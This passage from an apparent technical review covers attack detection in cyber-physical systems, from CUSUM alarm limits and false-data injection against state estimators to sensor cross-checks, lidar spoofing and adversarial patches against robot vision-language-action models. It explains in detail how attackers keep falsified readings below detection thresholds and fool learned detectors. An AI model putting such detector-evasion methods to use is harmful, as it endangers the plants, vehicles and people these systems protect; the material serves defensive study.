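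The operator can also set aside recordings of past attacks and of verified normal operation, and test every new baseline on both before using it. An operator doing this would have noticed the problem with GeCo's updated reference, which detected only 5% of SWaT's attack data, compared with 69% for the original. The test covers only the kinds of attack that were recorded, and the normal recordings become outdated like any other baseline. The operator must also protect all the recordings from tampering and theft.

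Finally, a person can review each update before it takes effect. At five minutes per signal, reviewing SWaT's 51 signals takes more than four hours, and reviewing WADI's 123 takes more than ten. The old baseline stays in use during the review and keeps producing false alarms. A reviewer who looks only at the data may approve a slow attack, because its readings look the same as those of an ageing meter. Checking the meter against a portable one requires a site visit, but it provides a measurement that the attacker may not control.

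## Setting an alarm that limits an attacker who knows it

A baseline gives the operator a residual for every reading. Most residuals are ordinary noise, and the alarm rule picks out the ones that deserve attention. An attacker who knows the rule will keep the residuals just small enough to pass, so the rule must also limit the harm the attacker can do without setting off the alarm.

### Stateless tests and CUSUM

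A stateless test looks at each residual on its own and raises an alarm if |*r*ₖ| > τ, where τ is the threshold. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − δ)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a separate threshold τ, and then resets *S* to zero. The operator sets δ slightly above the average size of a normal residual, so *S* keeps falling back towards zero while nothing is wrong.

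Suppose a level sensor in a water tank reports once a second and its normal residuals have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The operator might choose a stateless threshold of 6 millimetres, or a CUSUM with δ = 2 and τ = 20. If something holds the residual at 3 millimetres, the stateless test never raises an alarm, but the CUSUM does after 21 seconds, because *S* grows by 1 millimetre a second and then passes 20.

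An attacker who controls the sensor and knows the baseline can choose each residual exactly. Against the stateless test, the best choice is a residual of τ at every step, which adds up to *N*τ after *N* steps. Against CUSUM, *S* rises by at least |*r*ₖ| − δ at each step, so after *N* steps it is at least the sum of the residuals minus *N*δ. The attacker has to keep *S* at or below τ, which gives

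Σ|*r*ₖ| ≤ τ + *N*δ

Against CUSUM, the attacker can use up τ in one jump but then gains only δ per step. In the tank, a one-minute attack can hide an error of 360 millimetres from the stateless test and 140 millimetres from CUSUM. In the long run, the hidden error can grow by 6 millimetres a second under the stateless test and 2 millimetres a second under CUSUM.

The stateless test also has more false alarms at these settings. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, about one in 370 exceeds 6 millimetres, which causes a false alarm about every six minutes. The CUSUM would run for many hours between false alarms. Raising the stateless threshold to 8.8 millimetres would reduce its false alarms to about one a day, but would let the attacker hide 8.8 millimetres a second.

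But CUSUM depends more on an accurate baseline. If the baseline has drifted and the normal residual now averages 3 millimetres, *S* climbs as it would in an attack and sets off a false alarm roughly every 20 seconds. This may be one reason stateless tests have remained popular. Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of the earlier detectors they surveyed used them.

### How small errors overflow a tank

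Urbina and colleagues tested both rules on a tank in their water treatment plant. The tank fills from 0.5 metres until the sensor reports 0.8 metres, when the controller closes the inlet. It overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the true level, so the inlet closes too late.

Let *q* be the true fill rate and *r* the error that the attacker hides each second. The reported level rises at *q* − *r*, so it needs 0.3/(*q* − *r*) seconds to reach the shut-off point. In that time the true level rises by 0.3*q*/(*q* − *r*), which exceeds the intended 0.3 metres by

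0.3*r* / (*q* − *r*)

The table uses an illustrative fill rate of 0.01 metres a second.

| Hidden error per second | Time until the sensor reports 0.8 m | Excess water | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 s | 0 | 0.8 m |
| 0.002 m | 37.5 s | 0.075 m | 0.875 m |
| 0.005 m | 60 s | 0.3 m | 1.1 m, at the rim |
| 0.006 m | 75 s | 0.45 m | Overflow |

The stateless threshold of 6 millimetres allows the overflow in the last row. The CUSUM with δ = 2 limits the attacker to the second row plus a one-off jump of 20 millimetres, which brings the true level to 0.9 metres.

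The same CUSUM would not protect a slower tank. If the water rises by only 4 millimetres a second, a hidden error of 2 millimetres is half of what the water rises in a second, and the water reaches the rim even without the jump. The operator therefore has to compare δ with the speed of the process as well as with the noise.

These figures cover a single filling. An attacker who can continue while the tank drains carries the hidden error into the next filling. If the error can grow to 20 millimetres plus 2 millimetres a second without detection, it reaches 0.3 metres in 140 seconds, and the tank then overflows when the sensor reads 0.8 metres. The CUSUM slows this attack but can't stop it, though a separate float switch near the top of the tank that the attacker can't access could.

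### Worst undetected deviation against time between false alarms

Researchers usually score a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Against an attacker who adapts to every threshold, that share is zero for any detector, so it can't be used to compare detectors. Urbina and colleagues propose instead plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

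To draw the curve, the verifier picks a series of thresholds. For each one, the verifier works out the most damaging attack that stays below the threshold and records the resulting deviation. The verifier then runs the detector at that threshold on a recording without attacks and divides the recording's length by the number of alarms to get the average time between false alarms. "One false alarm every three hours" is easier to judge than "a false alarm rate of 0.1%", because interpreting the percentage requires knowing how often the detector makes a decision.

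In the tank, Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow at a setting that averaged 170 minutes between false alarms. That average is based on about three alarms in eight hours without attacks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55 minutes to 13 hours.

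The acid-dosing experiment shows that results against crude attacks can be misleading. Urbina and colleagues first made the pH sensor report a constantly high value, and both tests raised an alarm. They then made the acid pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped, and only CUSUM detected it. CUSUM also caught several random attacks, for a detection rate of 100%. Yet an attacker who knew the detector could push the pH below 5, where the acid damages membranes and pipes, and even the most detailed baseline only delayed this. The comparison of baselines also covered only settings that no operator would tolerate for long, with a false alarm at least about every two minutes.

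For the large US water facility, the researchers used recorded traffic to calculate what ten-minute attacks could have achieved, without launching any. CUSUM again allowed smaller deviations than the stateless test. Once *S* reached its threshold, the attacker could not increase it without triggering the alarm, and raising the threshold further made little difference. Under the stateless test, a higher threshold helped the attacker at every step. The researchers also found that combining related signals improves a baseline, but they assumed that the attacker controls only one of those signals.

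The stateless test did better in one case, a simulation of frequency control in a power grid, but only at settings that gave a false alarm every few seconds. The same simulation suggests that sensors are easier to attack undetected than actuators. An attacker who falsifies a reading chooses the exact number the detector receives, while the effect of a falsified command also depends on what else is happening, such as how much electricity consumers are using.

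An operator can use such a curve by first deciding how much harm is tolerable. If the tank can safely hold 0.2 metres of excess water, the operator finds the settings that keep the attacker from exceeding that limit, then checks whether the staff can handle the false alarms. If no setting satisfies both conditions, the operator needs a more accurate baseline, a larger safety margin or a reading that the attacker can't alter.

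### Alarms that tighten near unsafe states

A car with an empty road ahead has more time to gather evidence before raising an alarm than a car close to an obstacle. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore keep the CUSUM threshold τ fixed and change δ during operation. A smaller δ makes *S* grow faster, which triggers the alarm sooner but also causes more false alarms.

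Their detector first estimates a deadline, the earliest time a reading could become unsafe if it changed as fast as it ever did in past recordings. It then looks up a value of δ that should detect an attack before the deadline. Akowuah and Kong tested this by inserting ten simulated attacks of each kind into two and a half hours of data from a passenger car. The table gives the detection delays in seconds.

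| Attack | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error added to the reading | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.40 |
| Reading held at one value | 1.31 | 1.98 | 3.13 |
| Gradual change | 1.57 | 2.09 | 2.56 |
| True and false readings alternating | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.54 |
| Data delayed by ten seconds | 2.21 | 2.48 | 2.76 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.42 | 2.24 | 4.63 |

With a deadline of two seconds, the alarm catches the replay too late when δ is 0.5 but in time when δ is 0.2. None of these settings would catch the delayed data in time. Setting δ to zero made the false alarm rate very high, so it is not a solution.

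Akowuah and Kong assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, and they accept that a stealthy attack might evade it. An informed attacker can keep the alarm from tightening, because the detector calculates the deadline from the reported reading. In the water tank, the attacker reports a level that is too low, so the overflow seems further away than it is and the detector doesn't tighten the alarm as the danger grows. The CUSUM inequality suggests that tightening would otherwise limit this attacker too, since reducing δ from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the long-run error per step to a quarter.

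A more cautious design would calculate the deadline from the worst state that an undetected attacker could have reached. After 40 seconds, the tank's CUSUM could have missed an error of up to 0.1 metres, so the design should treat a reported level of 0.8 metres as 0.9 metres. This allowance grows over time, and the detector can reduce it only when a trustworthy measurement confirms the level.

### Errors that leave no residual

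Some false readings pass at any threshold because they do not change the residual. Suppose two pipes carry 40 and 60 litres a minute into a third, and each of the three has a flow meter. The readings are 40, 60 and 100. Changing the first reading to 50 creates a contradiction, because 50 and 60 don't add up to 100, but an attacker can remove it by also changing the third reading to 110. The operator then believes that the first pipe carries 50 litres a minute.

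Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove the general result. A control centre estimates *n* unknown quantities *x*, such as the voltage angles in the grid, from *m* meter readings *z*:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The matrix *H* describes how the quantities determine the readings, and *e* is measurement error. The centre computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving precise meters more weight through a matrix *W*:

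x̂ = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

It suspects bad data if the length of the residual *z* − *H*x̂ exceeds a threshold. Now the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any vector. In the formula, (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W* multiplied by *Hc* is simply *c*, so the estimate becomes x̂ + *c*. The new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(x̂ + *c*) = *z* − *H*x̂

which is the old residual. The attacker has shifted the estimate by an arbitrary amount without affecting the test.

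A more sophisticated test of the same readings would do no better, because *z* + *Hc* is exactly what untampered meters would report if the true state were *x* + *c*. The same is true of a neural network that receives only these readings. It can flag them only if the state *x* + *c* is itself implausible, for instance because the grid was in a very different state a minute earlier.

The attacker can't always choose *c* freely, because *Hc* must be zero at every meter the attacker doesn't control. Liu, Ning and Reiter show that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than *m* − *n* meters. The pipes have three meters and two unknown flows, so any two meters are enough. With fewer, whether an attack exists depends on which meters the attacker controls. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen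 quantity.

The attack is hard to carry out in practice. The attacker needs to know *H*, which depends on how the grid is connected and changes with maintenance and equipment failures. Power companies normally keep that information in their control centres, and many of the meters are in guarded substations. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the grid that becomes inaccurate for large systems. However, the attacker can combine the invisible error with a visible one small enough to stay below the alarm threshold.

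Protecting some of the meters rules out the attack completely if their readings alone determine every unknown quantity, because any nonzero *c* would then change at least one protected reading. For the pipes, protecting two of the three meters is enough. In general, the operator has to protect at least *n* meters, chosen so that none merely repeats what the others measure.

### Hidden errors that grow over time

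In a moving system, an error that an attacker hides now may grow or fade later. One example is a system with one state, in which each step multiplies any existing error by λ. If the baseline predicts each reading from the previous reported one, and the attacker adds an error of 1 unit at every step, the hidden error follows *E*ₖ₊₁ = λ*E*ₖ + 1.

| λ | Behaviour of an error left alone | Hidden error after 60 steps |
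|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Fades, like extra heat in a draughty room | About 10 units |
| 1 | Persists, like extra water in a closed tank | 60 units |
| 1.1 | Grows, like the tilt of a pole balanced on its end | About 3,000 units |

A small δ therefore protects the draughty room well but the balanced pole poorly, because the attacker needs only a little time with the pole.

A real machine has several states, and an error in one can affect the others. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error that keep their shape from step to step while each changes size by its own factor λ. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, restate a theorem for linear systems with a Kalman filter, the standard method of estimating a state from noisy readings. In such a system, an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large while alarms stay as rare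 as in normal operation if and only if some unstable pattern shows up only in sensors the attacker controls. If the attacker controls every sensor, any unstable pattern is enough.

Which sensors the operator protects therefore matters more than how many. Suppose a car has a satellite receiver and a wheel-speed sensor, and the attacker controls the receiver. An error in position persists, like the water in the tank, and the wheel sensor doesn't detect it because the speed is correct. The wheel sensor does limit how quickly the false position can drift from the true one. If the alarm tolerates a mismatch of 0.1 metres a second, the position can be wrong by 6 metres after a minute and 360 metres after an hour. A protected source of position, such as recognised landmarks, would limit the total error.

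*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition that covers persistent errors as well as growing ones. If the uncompromised sensors alone would eventually reveal every error pattern that doesn't fade by itself, the operator can design the state estimator to keep the hidden error within a fixed limit, even against an attacker who fully knows the machine, the controller and the detector.

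Huisman and colleagues then redesign the controller so that attacks within the alarm's limit do less harm. Many controllers produce the same behaviour when there are no attacks or disturbances, but react differently to false readings. The method calculates an outer boundary around all the states that a stealthy attacker could push the system into, and picks the controller that makes the enclosed region smallest. They demonstrated it in a simulation of four connected water tanks. A smaller region can still be unsafe, because it can include the level at which a tank overflows. The method also requires a linear controller, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network.

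No residual of this kind can help if the attacker controls all the sensors and all the commands. Urbina and colleagues note that the attacker can then drive the machine anywhere while reporting exactly what the detector expects. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) describes how an attacker between the machine and its controller could prepare such an attack from intercepted data, without knowing the equations beforehand. The data must show how the machine responds to varied commands, so the attacker learns less from a plant that has run at one setting for months, but can wait for a start-up or a change of product.

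In *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for a better signal by computing a residual in the commands as well as the usual one in the sensor readings. The command residual is the difference between the command that arrives and the command that the control law should have produced. They argue that attacks and ordinary uncertainties, including faults, affect different parts of the combined data, which would help to tell a broken sensor from a falsified one. For attacks that a passive detector still misses, they also consider watermarks, which are small secret variations added to the commands.

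### Concealment from learned detectors

An attacker can hide an error from a neural baseline even though it has no simple matrix *H* from which to calculate one. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) showed this for detectors based on reconstruction error, such as autoencoders. In its scenario, the attacker has already disturbed a water network and controls some of the readings that reach the central monitoring system.

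Replaying old normal readings hid attacks poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the signals. With fewer, the replayed readings no longer matched the genuine ones around them, and alarms increased. For example, a replayed tank level might stay constant while an untampered flow meter shows water flowing in.

Erba and colleagues then built two attackers who preserve these relationships. One knows the detector and repeatedly adjusts a few readings until the reconstruction error is too small to raise an alarm. The other has only recorded data and a rough idea of what kind of detector is in use, and trains a separate network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. Once trained, the network converts each reading in milliseconds. The altered readings also evaded detectors with a different design. On the WADI water distribution data, altering 4 of 82 sensor readings reduced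 the share of attack records the detector caught from 68% to 12%.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a similar result by Zizzo and colleagues for a forecasting detector on the SWaT water treatment data, where an attacker had to control an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors to hide an attack. The paper also presents an attack that changes only when the data arrive, leaving every value intact. An alarm rule that examines only the values cannot detect this attack, so the detector should check arrival times too.

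Khazraei and colleagues trained neural networks to steer a machine with false readings, which is a different task from hiding an attack from a monitoring system. A network's training score rose with the error in the estimated state and fell with the residual. The researchers set the detector to raise a false alarm on about one step in a hundred and counted an attack as successful only if alarms stayed that rare.

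In simulation, the best-trained networks toppled a balancing pendulum in all 100 trials. An older method based on a linear model never tilted it past 60 degrees without detection, because the linear model is accurate only near the upright position. The networks also moved a simulated car 10 metres from the centre of its lane in every trial by falsifying its sideways position and heading readings. In a more realistic driving simulator, they caused collisions by falsifying only the satellite position, and the residual jumped only at the moment of impact.

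The attacker in these results could practise on a copy of the system and knew how its state estimator worked. Both this and the use of a stateless detector helped the attacker. Khazraei and colleagues say their method extends to tests that use a window of residuals, but the CUSUM inequality suggests that the car would have drifted more slowly under such a test.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) considers an attacker who knows less, with only recordings of a vehicle's normal data and no access to the estimator or the detector. It warns that a detector that performs well against conventional attacks may still fail against attacks shaped to resemble normal traffic.

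### Searching a detector for blind spots

A defender can look for such attacks before an attacker does. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, extend the idea behind the hidden error *Hc* to learned detectors and learned decisions. For a given set of compromised sensors, they calculate two things about any small change *b* that the attacker could make. The matrix *J* gives the change in the detector's residual, and the vector *u* gives the change in the decision. Their "visibility margin" is the smallest residual change that must accompany one unit of harm:

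Γ = min ‖*Jb*‖ over all *b* for which *u*ᵀ*b* = 1

If Γ is zero, the attacker can make at least small changes to the decision without moving the residual. Suppose each unit of error in a pressure reading changes the residual by 1, but each unit of error in a temperature reading changes it by only 0.01. The same detector then protects a decision that depends on pressure with a margin of 1, but an equally sensitive decision that depends on temperature with a margin of only 0.01.

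Chebolu and colleagues tested this on recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Four models used the data to estimate the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. A detector based on principal components flagged 82.8% of random errors in single channels, with false alarms on 3.2% of normal cases. But it had a blind spot that an attacker could use for 64.7% of the combinations of decision and compromised channels. The detector compressed 85 features into 8 residual values, which left many ways to change the features without changing the residual. A version that kept all 85 features had no blind spots of this exact kind.

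In a comparison of attacks, changing the readings in whichever direction most affected the decision set off the alarm in about 98% of cases. Changing them in the direction the detector noticed least reduced alarms to about 37%, but only 5% to 7% of those attacks made a faulty part look healthier than it was. Of the attacks that took both the detector and the decision into account, about half set off the alarm and 12% to 17% made a faulty part look healthier. Testing with random errors, or with attacks designed only to avoid detection, would therefore have understated the danger.

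Two learned detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exact blind spots, but some directions were far less visible to them than others. In each training run, the tailored attacks found between 24 and 39 vulnerable combinations of channels and decisions out of 128. Keeping the models secret would have helped only partly, because attackers who trained their own imitations of the models still achieved between about a third and all of the harm on the principal-components detector, with hardly any change in the residual.

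The margin takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to calculate, so a verifier can use it to decide which cases to check first. Ten checks ordered by the margin found a median of four confirmed failures, compared with none in random order and two when cases were ranked by how close they already were to the alarm. Ranking cases by how strongly the readings influence the decision also found four, but the margin has the advantage of indicating what the detector misses. A low margin is a warning, not proof that an attack would work, because the margin describes only small changes. Chebolu and colleagues confirmed every failure by running the attack against the complete system.

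A direct check on one source can remove several blind spots. In a second test, a model predicted crop yields from five sources of data, which an attacker could compromise in 31 combinations. Six of these left a harmful blind spot. Checking the fertiliser figures independently cut this to two, and adding a check on the acreage removed both.

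## Checking sensors against one another

An attacker who controls a reading can make it match any baseline, but a sensor outside the attacker's control may still contradict it. Whether it does depends on what that sensor measures, what could make both sensors wrong at once, and how hard it is to falsify both.

### When a second source helps

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software doesn't compare sensors, although nobody attacked the aircraft and the software was not learned. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the nose that measure the angle of the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift. A flight-control function called MCAS used only one of these sensors on any flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into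 the Java Sea. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor. A false reading from one sensor also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, which can stay off when they disagree. A controller that can't do without the measurement needs a third source. It can then use the middle of the three values, which lies within the range of the two genuine readings if only one sensor is wrong.

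The sources must also observe the same thing. A lidar can cover the area all around a car, while a front camera covers only the area ahead, so an object beside the car can be missing from the camera image even when the lidar data is correct. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) describes how security-aware fusion relies on an estimate of each sensor's field of view. If that estimate comes from the lidar's own data, an attacker who falsifies the data may corrupt the estimate too.

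Independence matters for faults as well as attacks. If two thermometers each fail on one day in a thousand, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as ice or a software error, they fail together on about one day in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

Duplicate sensors are especially weak against an attacker. Two identical gyroscopes have similar resonances, so one loudspeaker can disturb both, and two parts from one supplier may contain the same trojan. A lidar and a camera are harder to falsify together because they respond to different signals, but an attacker can still affect both by placing an object in the road.

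### Blending readings and comparing them

Sensor fusion and consistency checks both use several sensors, but they do different things with a disagreement. Fusion blends the readings into one estimate. A simple method weights each reading by its precision:

*x* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sensors' errors. Suppose a robot's wheel sensors report that it has moved 10 metres and its satellite receiver reports 16, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The fused estimate is 13 metres. The controller receives a plausible number and no sign that the sensors disagreed. If the spoofed satellite signal looks clean enough that the software assigns it a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the estimate moves to 14.8.

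A consistency check compares the readings before they are combined. Here they differ by 6 metres, while ordinary errors would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres (√(1² + 1²)). The difference is more than four standard deviations, which is a good reason to raise an alarm.

Tracking software commonly tests whether a new detection is close enough to an object's predicted position before using it to update the track. Like other stateless tests, this test can miss a series of small errors.

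The stage at which a system fuses its sensor data determines what a verifier can compare. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines raw data or low-level features, from late fusion, which combines the objects that each sensor's software has already detected. With late fusion, a verifier can project the lidar's box onto the camera image and measure how much it overlaps the camera's box. Early fusion produces no separate lists of objects to compare, so the operator would have to run an extra detector on each sensor's data to get them.

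### Checking position against motion

A vehicle that really moves 5 metres must also turn its wheels and accelerate. The verifier can therefore compare changes in the vehicle's satellite-derived position with wheel counts and inertial readings. This catches a sudden jump in position, or a reported turn that the gyroscope did not measure.

Inertial sensors become less useful for checking satellite positions over time because their own position error grows. Software calculates position from an accelerometer by adding up acceleration to get speed, then adding up speed to get distance, so a constant acceleration error *b* becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 0.5 metres after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. A false satellite position that drifts by 0.1 metres a second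 has moved 6 metres after a minute, which is well within the inertial sensor's error. Wheel sensors drift less, but they misread distance when the wheels slip.

Many systems also use the satellite position to correct the inertial sensor's errors. This improves accuracy in normal operation but makes the comparison less reliable, because a slow spoofing attack can cause the software to adjust an accurate accelerometer's readings until they agree with the false position. The check needs a copy of the motion data that the satellite receiver has not influenced.

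The sources available for this check depend on the machine. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, ground robots and drones measure local movement with wheel or inertial sensors, often combined with estimates from successive images or lidar scans. Self-driving cars typically find their position by satellite or by matching sensor data to a detailed map. The map provides the second position source needed to detect a slow drift.

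### Checking lidar against physics, cameras and time

Lidar data can be inconsistent with itself, because a laser beam does not pass through a solid car. CARLO, a check that Sun and colleagues published in 2020, treats a detected object as fake if many beams appear to have passed through it and returned from behind. Shadow-Catcher examines the "shadow" behind the object, where a real object would leave few returns.

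In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt both checks and found serious weaknesses. CARLO worked against fake cars close to the victim but hardly at all against fake cars 30 metres away. Lidar beams spread out with distance, so few would pass through a distant object's outline even if nothing were there. An attacker could also hide a real car by adding random points behind it, which made the car look transparent, so CARLO discarded it. In simulation, this worked on roughly 40% of cars 50 metres away. Shadow-Catcher, applied to the output of four camera-lidar detectors, rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects. Its original evaluation had used the true positions of objects, which a car on the road does not have.

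Comparing lidar with a camera works better against an attacker who ignores the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues placed fake cars in lidar data without regard to the camera image. Even without a special defence, three of the four camera-lidar detectors they tested generally accepted less than 5% of the fakes. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even on untampered data.

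A disagreement between lidar and camera is still hard to interpret. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack in which a mirror reflects the laser so that an object appears in the lidar data but not in the camera image. A similar mismatch occurs without an attack when, for example, the camera misses a dark object at night. Relying on the lidar makes the car brake for nothing during an attack, but relying on the camera may make it hit a real object that the camera missed.

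A detector can also compare a sensor's readings over time. A real car moves continuously, so its earlier positions limit where it can be now. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies this constraint to detected objects. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) instead checks whether each cluster of lidar points stays coherent from frame to frame. On recorded driving data, it caught more than 85% of spoofed objects with a false positive rate below 10%. Even a 5% rate would flag one genuine object in 20 as fake, which is high for a system that makes a car ignore objects.

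A nearby vehicle can provide a more independent view. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares lidar scans from neighbouring vehicles, on the grounds that an attacker can typically spoof only one vehicle at a time. The method correctly identified every type of attack simulated, including fake and hidden obstacles. It needs another equipped vehicle with a view of the same place, and the operator has to trust the data that vehicle sends.

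### Comparing a robot's camera with its joints

A robot arm with one camera and no lidar can still check the camera against measurements of its own posture. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, by Wang, Li and Xu, builds such a check for VLA models. It relies on the fact that an adversarial patch can change where the model sees the arm but not the angles of its joints.

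The method first predicts where the arm should appear in the camera image. The manufacturer's drawings give the shapes of the wrist, palm and gripper, and the joint readings give their positions. Because the camera's position and optics are known, software can project these parts onto the image. The model's visual encoder divides the image into a grid of cells, and the method marks every cell that should contain part of the arm.

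It then estimates the arm's location using the model's encoder, which turns each cell into a list of numbers called features. From clean training images, Wang, Li and Xu calculate the mean and covariance of the features for arm cells and for background cells. For a new cell *k*, the method calculates the distance *D*_R from the arm features and *D*_B from the background features, adjusting both for normal variation. The difference *D*_B − *D*_R measures how much the cell resembles the arm. The method converts these differences into weights *w*ₖ that add up to 1.

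The final score measures how far the cells that look like the arm are from the place where the arm should be:

*S* = √(Σ *w*ₖ *d*ₖ²)

Here *d*ₖ is the distance from cell *k* to the nearest marked cell, so a marked cell contributes zero. If 90% of the weight is on the real arm and 10% is on a patch ten cells away, the score is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2 cells. If half the weight is on the patch, the score rises to 7.1.

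Wang, Li and Xu compared this check with five detectors that use only the image. They tested OpenVLA and π0 in the LIBERO simulator with several adversarial patches and with a "phantom robot", a second arm added to the picture. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four groups of tasks, as a range where there were several patches.

| Detector | What it examines | Seven patches, OpenVLA | Phantom, OpenVLA | Three patches, π0 | Phantom, π0 |
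|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-proprioceptive consistency | Arm's apparent position against its joints | 0.990–0.999 | 0.974 | 0.986–0.998 | 0.950 |
| Deep kNN | Distance from familiar image features | 0.942–0.994 | 0.781 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.713 |
| Jedi | Unusually complex image regions | 0.929–0.984 | 0.501 | 0.931–0.985 | 0.497 |
| Feature Squeezing | Change in output after simplifying the image | 0.903–0.932 | 0.533 | 0.566–0.995 | 0.621 |
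| ARMOR | Unusual attention inside the model | 0.829–0.959 | 0.509 | 0.439–0.921 | 0.477 |
| LGS | Sharp local changes in the image | 0.379–0.931 | 0.502 | 0.765–1.000 | 0.543 |

For the patches, adding the joint readings improves little on the best image-only detector, and Deep kNN does slightly better on π0. The joint readings help much more with the phantom arm. It looks like a normal robot arm, so a detector that searches for strange textures misses it, and most image-only detectors perform at about chance. The joint readings expose the phantom arm because they are inconsistent with an arm in that position.

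The researchers set the alarm threshold without using any attacks. They added patches of random noise to clean images and chose a threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of them. At that setting, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, and it flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. At the 1.7% rate, if the errors were independent, a robot that checked 50 images per task would raise a false alarm in more than half of its tasks.

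False alarms do little harm here because the robot keeps moving. The method finds the image cells that contribute most to the mismatch, excludes those where the arm should be, and hides the rest from the model one by one until the score falls below the threshold. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from at most 10% to between 40% and 75%, depending on the attack and the tasks. On clean images, success rates changed by at most three percentage points for either model.

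In the toy-duck trials on the real arm, the defence raised successes under attack from 5 of 20 to 16 of 20, compared with 19 of 20 in clean trials. The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to be chance, though the remaining gap between 16 and 19 could be.

Wang, Li and Xu also tested attackers who know about the defence. One attack was designed to disrupt the robot's actions without changing the arm's image features. Another included the detector's score in the patch's training objective. Both attacks remained effective but detectable under a weak constraint, while a strong constraint made them about as harmless as a patch of random noise. This is encouraging, but both attacks modify the same existing method, and the researchers tested them only on OpenVLA with one group of tasks. A different attack might not depend on confusing the model about its own arm.

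Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge this limit. If a patch makes the duck appear 10 centimetres to the left, the arm still looks normal and the score doesn't change. They argue that such an attack needs detailed knowledge of the task, which makes it harder to reuse. But an attacker who can watch a robot do the same job every day may have that knowledge.

The method also assumes that the joint sensors are correct. If an attacker falsifies their readings, the marked cells move, and the detector may reject a clean image or accept a phantom arm that matches the false readings. Even without an attacker, a knock to the camera can cause a mismatch. The detector could already pick up simulated camera rotations of three degrees, with an AUROC of 0.85 for OpenVLA and 0.88 for π0. This is useful to a maintenance team, but they can't tell from an alarm alone whether to look for a patch or a loose bracket.

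### The frustum attack

A single camera image shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance. Extending the outline of a car in the image into space gives a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum, and an object anywhere in that region can match the same part of the image. Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack exploits this by adding false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, within its frustum. The camera shows a car in the right direction, so fusion matches the car to the false points.

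The attacker doesn't touch the camera or need to know which detection model the victim uses. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million cases on recorded driving data, with three lidar-only detectors and four camera-lidar detectors. At least one attack created a false car for almost all target cars between 15 and 60 metres away, though one detector was less vulnerable beyond 40 metres. This measures the attacker's best result, because a target counts as vulnerable if any tested combination of point count and distance worked. In one example, 20 false points 7 metres behind a car made the detector report the car in the wrong place, despite 238 genuine points.

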